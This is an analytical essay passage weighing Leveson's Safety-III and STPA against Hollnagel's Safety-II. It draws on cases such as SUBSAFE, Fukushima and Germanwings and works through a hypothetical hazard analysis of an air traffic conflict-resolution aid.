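Leveson says that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not come across an industry that manages safety the way Hollnagel's Safety-I describes. Engineers have tried to prevent accidents in advance for at least a century, and investigation is a small part of their work. She accuses Hollnagel of attacking a straw man, for example by saying that accident analysts and risk assessors assume designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. But engineers talk about "unknown unknowns", and if they thought they had foreseen every danger, they would have no reason to assess risk.

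Her best counterexample is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. It concentrates on a single hazard, a submarine flooding and being unable to recover. Before 1963, the United States lost a submarine every two or three years in peacetime. At that rate it would have lost between 19 and 28 over the next 57 years, but it lost none in the programme. With no accidents to investigate, the programme relies on audits, certification and training. This before-and-after comparison can't prove that SUBSAFE prevented the losses, but the programme does show that people can work to prevent failures without waiting for them to happen.

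Hollnagel has a partial defence. *From protection to resilience* (Hollnagel, 2008) drew an early version of the same contrast, under the names Theory W and Theory Z, and called them "idealised positions", which need not describe any real organisation. Leveson also partly agrees with him. She thinks workplace safety, which deals with injuries to staff, comes closest to Safety-I, and that hospitals have put much of their effort into investigating harm afterwards. According to her own table, conventional safety engineers explain accidents as chains of failures leading back to a root cause, which is more or less what Hollnagel says. Bainbridge had already described engineers who automated work because they considered the operator unreliable.

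Leveson's account of the history is more convincing than Safety-II's. Haavik notes that hardly anybody outside the Safety-II community uses the label Safety-I. Misdescribing the older approach does practical harm if it leads a manager to cut hazard analysis as old-fashioned and reactive. But Safety-II may still be useful despite this mistake.

### More successes and more failures

Leveson also objects that "goes right" and "goes wrong" are too vague to manage. In one of her examples, a chemical plant goes right when it produces its daily quota and goes wrong when it releases toxic chemicals. It can produce more and pollute more at the same time. Air traffic control could have the same problem, as these made-up figures show:

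| | Flights | Lost separation | Went right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new conflict aid | 1,000 | 2 | 998 |
| With the aid | 1,250 | 3 | 1,247 |

With the aid, 249 more flights go right and one more goes wrong. The failure rate rises from 0.20% to 0.24%, so each flight is slightly less safe, but a manager who counts successes will see an improvement.

A supporter of Safety-II can fix this by counting the proportion of flights that keep their separation, but that just inverts Safety-I's measure. Haavik records a standing criticism that Safety-II reverts to Safety-I once somebody sets limits on what counts as success. EUROCONTROL's longer definition, the ability to succeed under varying conditions, mostly avoids this objection because it concerns an ability rather than a count.

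Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders consider unacceptable. This is clearer, but stakeholders can still disagree about which losses those are. An airline may consider a day of cancelled flights unacceptable, while a controller may accept it if it keeps aircraft apart. Her approach at least requires them to settle this before anyone designs the system.

### What can people learn from success?

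Leveson believes most major accidents result from the overconfidence that success brings. When nothing bad happens, people think the risk has fallen, but only their perception of it has. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in how operators worked led to a massive overdose. She therefore thinks people learn little from success. She sees no reason for investigators to study how things usually go right, because they already know, for example, why a driver who brakes in time doesn't crash.

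The warning about overconfidence is sound, and Hollnagel agrees with it. He wrote that a resilient system "accepts a constant sense of unease". Managers who celebrate successful adaptation still need protection against complacency, such as a record of how close each success came to failure.

Her claim that investigators already understand success is weaker, and one of her own cases counts against it. A hospital patient went into surgery without a needed medication. The nurse had never given it in similar cases and nothing bad had happened, but this type of surgery was new to the hospital. Nobody had told the nurse that giving it was now her job. The usual conversation between doctor and nurse did not cover it, because it had never mattered before. The electronic record did not show who was responsible, and everyone thought somebody else was giving it.

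Leveson uses the case to show that blaming the nurse would miss the real causes. But most of those causes lie in how staff normally worked, which is what Hollnagel wants investigators to find out. Investigators using Leveson's approach identified them only after the same thing had happened three times. Someone watching ordinary shifts might have noticed earlier that nobody confirmed who gave which drug. But to see the danger, the observer would also have had to ask what the new surgery required, which is a question from hazard analysis.

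### Should designers rely on people to adapt?

For people who supervise automation, the most important disagreement is about when humans can intervene. Hollnagel says people can detect that something is going wrong and step in. Leveson replies that they can do so only if the design gives them information that reveals the problem, an accurate picture of the current state while there is still time to act, and some means of acting. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the operators were highly trained and tried hard to respond. But the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and without power they could not see what was happening in the reactors or do much about it.

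She therefore wants designers to remove hazards before anyone has to adapt to them. Hospital staff sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line, so a patient may get liquid food through a line meant for medication. Praising nurses for catching wrong connections does not, by itself, remove the hazard. A hospital can also train nurses to check connections and help them notice mistakes quickly, but it is better to buy connectors that do not fit the wrong tube.

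Hollnagel argues that design alone can never be enough to ensure safety. Because large operations are intractable, their procedures always have gaps, which people must fill by adjusting what they do. He concludes that safety by design must be "complemented by safety by management", meaning that people watch the operation and control how it varies. EUROCONTROL's 2013 white paper similarly called Safety-I and Safety-II complementary.

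His argument shows that designers will miss some hazards, but it doesn't excuse them for leaving hazards they could have found. Leveson says that engineers keep people in systems to deal with the unexpected, and she admits that "resilience will always be limited" because nobody can give an operator unlimited information or control. So the two disagree less than their language suggests. They differ on how many hazards engineers can find beforehand, and neither offers a figure. The failure at NATS supports both of them. Better software would have set the flight plan aside, and supervisors had to limit traffic because the software in use didn't.

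Hollnagel goes too far, however, when he infers that safety "cannot be managed by constraints". People sometimes have to adjust their work, but it does not follow that a designer should never block an adjustment. Leveson's example is the locked cockpit door. It keeps attackers out, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used it to lock out his captain and flew the plane into a mountain. She still thinks the lock is right, because an attack from outside is more likely. Crews now have codes to override the lock.

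Cooper criticises leaving safety decisions to workers more broadly. His example is deep-sea fishing, where the skipper alone decides when to stop, and skippers keep fishing in ever more dangerous conditions. He cites research in which fatal incident rates halved where formal safety structures were in place, and calls this the clearest contrast yet between the two philosophies. This is good evidence against leaving one person to make safety decisions under commercial pressure. However, the skipper has neither the reserves nor the support for stopping work that Provan and colleagues want organisations to provide.

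### When the first mistake can kill

In *Variability*, a 2019 conference paper, Ale, Hartford and Slater raise the related objection that Safety-II and resilience engineering rely on people learning to adapt through a form of trial, error and correction. An error has to happen before anyone can correct it, and it may be fatal. Society is resilient to the collapse of a highway bridge in the sense that it can rebuild the bridge, but that doesn't help the people who were on it. The three also argue that managers who believe people will cope will put less effort into prevention.

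People can learn from small errors, which partly answers the objection. In the example of the wrong wind forecast, the controller notices a third speed change in five minutes, while all the aircraft are still safely apart. She can also make mistakes in a simulator. Learning this way works when a failure begins with small, reversible signs, but not when an aid handles every ordinary conflict perfectly and then, in one rare arrangement of traffic, turns one aircraft towards another. The objection still holds for failures without early signs, which need to be prevented.

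Leveson's approach shares some of this problem. She says that performance variability is a concern only when it goes outside safe boundaries. She also accepts Jens Rasmussen's idea that people drift towards those boundaries in search of efficiency and usually discover where the boundaries are by crossing them. Hazard analysts can identify some boundaries before anyone crosses them, but if Rasmussen is right, they will not find them all.

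Ale and colleagues would keep Safety-II but combine it with Safety-I, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. They think Safety-II seems better suited than Safety-I to systems that use artificial intelligence, because such systems change as they process new information and operators have to deal with behaviour that nobody determined in advance.

### Is resilience anything new?

Hollnagel has argued that safety is a by-product of what an organisation does, not something it has. Cooper objects that the same is true of resilience, so resilience engineers have replaced one by-product with another.

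Cooper's objection is fair when people use the word loosely. If "resilient" only means that an organisation came through a disturbance, it describes the result without explaining it. But some of what people call resilience exists before any disturbance. For example, anyone can check in advance whether a control room has a qualified controller on standby. The objection fails for capacities of that kind, provided that somebody names and measures them.

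Cooper also says the practices are old. Analysts have compared planned work with actual work since the 1960s, when they studied jobs in order to design training. Companies have long used short briefings before a job, pauses to reassess the risk and the right to stop work. He accepts FRAM as an exception, and joint activity testing is arguably another. Hollnagel would not deny most of this, since Cooper quotes him and a co-author as saying that Safety-II is a new perspective, not a new discipline or practice. A new perspective can still lead managers to use an old practice more often or for a different purpose, but they should not pay for the practice as if it were new.

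Two of Cooper's other arguments are weaker. He says that resilience engineering means operating as close as possible to failure, which leads to failures, then to new barriers, and so to the bureaucracy that its supporters dislike. This description, which he takes from another researcher, does not fit Provan and colleagues, who want people to give up production when they get too close to the limits. He also argues that if only 99.9% of 125 million American workers had stayed safe in 2019, 125,000 could have died, whereas 5,333 did. But no supporter of Safety-II proposes to settle for 99.9%, and he misstates the share of workers who died as 0.000000008%, when it was about 0.004%.

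### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson calls her alternative Safety-III. It extends System Safety, a practice American engineers developed for military systems in the 1950s. Its central idea is that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce a constraint, such as keeping two aircraft at least 5 miles apart, which can happen even when every part is working. She defines resilience as the ability of the whole system, including its people, to maintain such constraints when something unplanned happens.

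Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a controller, whether a person or a program, needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, feedback about the current state, and a model of how the process behaves. A person who supervises software also needs a model of the software. Accidents often occur when one of these models no longer matches reality.

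One of Dobbe's examples is a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Investigators found that the system could not identify a crossing truck and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that the car should either detect such trucks or allow Autopilot only where missing one cannot create a hazard. Neither remedy depends on an alert driver, although he also wants better measures to keep drivers engaged.

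### STPA for a conflict aid

STPA is Leveson's method for finding these constraints before an accident. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control loop, and looks for ways in which each control action could be unsafe. Here is a made-up analysis of an aid that resolves conflicts by changing the speed or heading of aircraft. The loss is a collision, and the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the required separation. The loop is:

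controller ⇄ aid ⇄ aircraft

The controller can also bypass the aid and speak to pilots by radio.

| Link | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and aid | Setting limits, adding space, switching it off | Predicted conflicts, instructions sent, aircraft marked as dealt with |
| Aid and aircraft | Changes of speed or heading | Position, altitude and speed |
| Controller and aircraft | Clearances by radio | Radar picture, pilots' replies |

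Dobbe lists four types of control error, and the analyst checks the aid's instructions for each of them:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Two aircraft will lose separation and the aid sends nothing | The aid must resolve each predicted conflict or hand it to the controller by a set time |
| Incorrect | The aid slows one aircraft into the path of a third | The aid must check each instruction against all nearby traffic |
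| Wrong timing | The instruction arrives too late for the aircraft to respond | The aid must allow for the time that pilots and aircraft need |
| Wrong duration | The aid cancels a speed change before the aircraft have passed each other | The aid must keep the change until radar shows that they are clear |

The analyst then looks for reasons why each unsafe action might occur. One is that the aid relies on a wrong wind forecast. Suppose the forecast is wrong by 30 knots along an aircraft's route. In a prediction 10 minutes ahead, the aid will misplace that aircraft by:

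30 × 10 ÷ 60 = 5 nautical miles

The errors largely cancel out for two aircraft in line, but they may not for two on crossing routes, and the required separation is only 5 miles. The analyst might therefore add a constraint that the aid must compare its past predictions with the radar, and must leave more space and warn the controller if it is wrong by a mile. An error of 30 knots adds up to a mile in 2 minutes, whereas in the earlier alarm-based example the controller had nothing to act on for twenty minutes.

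The analyst examines the controller's own actions in the same way. She might fail to restrict a faulty aid, restrict one that is working, act too late, or lift the restriction too soon. For each possibility, the analyst asks what on her screen could make it seem reasonable. Asking why a controller might ignore a real conflict could lead the analyst to require that the aid not mark an aircraft as dealt with until radar shows that the conflict has gone. This constraint would rule out the false markings in Borghini's simulation.

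### What a surprise does to the constraints

These constraints can guard against failures that nobody foresaw, because most of them describe a state to avoid, whatever its cause. The comparison with radar would also reveal a programming error or a pilot flying more slowly than instructed, even if the analyst had thought of neither. This answers much of the criticism that hazard analysis covers only failures that somebody has already listed.

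An unforeseen failure can still get past a constraint, for example by affecting the check as well as the aid. If a radar fault shifts an aircraft's position in the data that both use, the prediction and the radar will agree, and both will be wrong. Similarly, NATS's backup converter failed because it ran the same software as the primary one.

The constraint can also create danger. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its computers registered it as still in the air and blocked the reverse thrust the pilots needed to slow down. Blocking reverse thrust in flight is sensible, but the designers had not foreseen that the computers could be wrong in this way. The conflict aid could fail similarly. Suppose its designers program it never to suggest an instruction that brings two aircraft within 5 miles of each other. If an aircraft then loses cabin pressure and dives through busy airspace,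 and every possible instruction breaks the rule, the aid will suggest nothing when the controller most needs the least bad option.

Leveson asks whether the person or the software should have final authority in such cases, but gives no general answer. Letting people overrule the computer would have helped at Warsaw but would not help against a pilot like the one at Germanwings. The choice is easier for the conflict aid, which should display a clear message that it has no safe solution, show the option that keeps the aircraft farthest apart, and let the controller do something else.

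The analysts may also have left out a loss. The designers of NATS's converter protected controllers from corrupt data. If they had also given enough weight to losing service across the country, they would have had a reason to keep the converter running.

### Where both sides would build the same aid

Leveson and the proponents of Safety-II would agree on a good deal of the aid's design, though for different reasons.

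| Feature | Reason under STPA | Reason under Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| The aid displays the wind it assumes | The controller needs to know when the aid's model is wrong | People notice odd behaviour sooner when they can see what lies behind it |
| She can add space without switching the aid off | She needs an effective way to restore a constraint | People need options between acceptance and takeover |
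| Engineers study her corrections | They may reveal a false assumption in the design | They show how the work succeeds on ordinary days |
| She can ask for less traffic | Too much traffic makes every other action late | Adaptive capacity depends on spare time |

Cooper's suggestion for reconciling the two camps would also fit. He would have strict rules where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as in an area of a plant that handles toxic gas, and looser ones in the plant's offices. Controllers have to work under both kinds of rules at one desk, because the minimum separation is strict but how they achieve it is largely up to them.

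The two sides would disagree about how to spend a limited budget. If a control centre could afford only an independent check on the aid or a standby controller, Leveson's principles would support buying the check, because it addresses the hazard directly. Woods's principles would support paying for the controller, who could also help with problems the check misses. The better choice depends on which failures occur later. A centre could begin by running its aid on recorded traffic with deliberately corrupted data to see how many of the faults the proposed check would catch.
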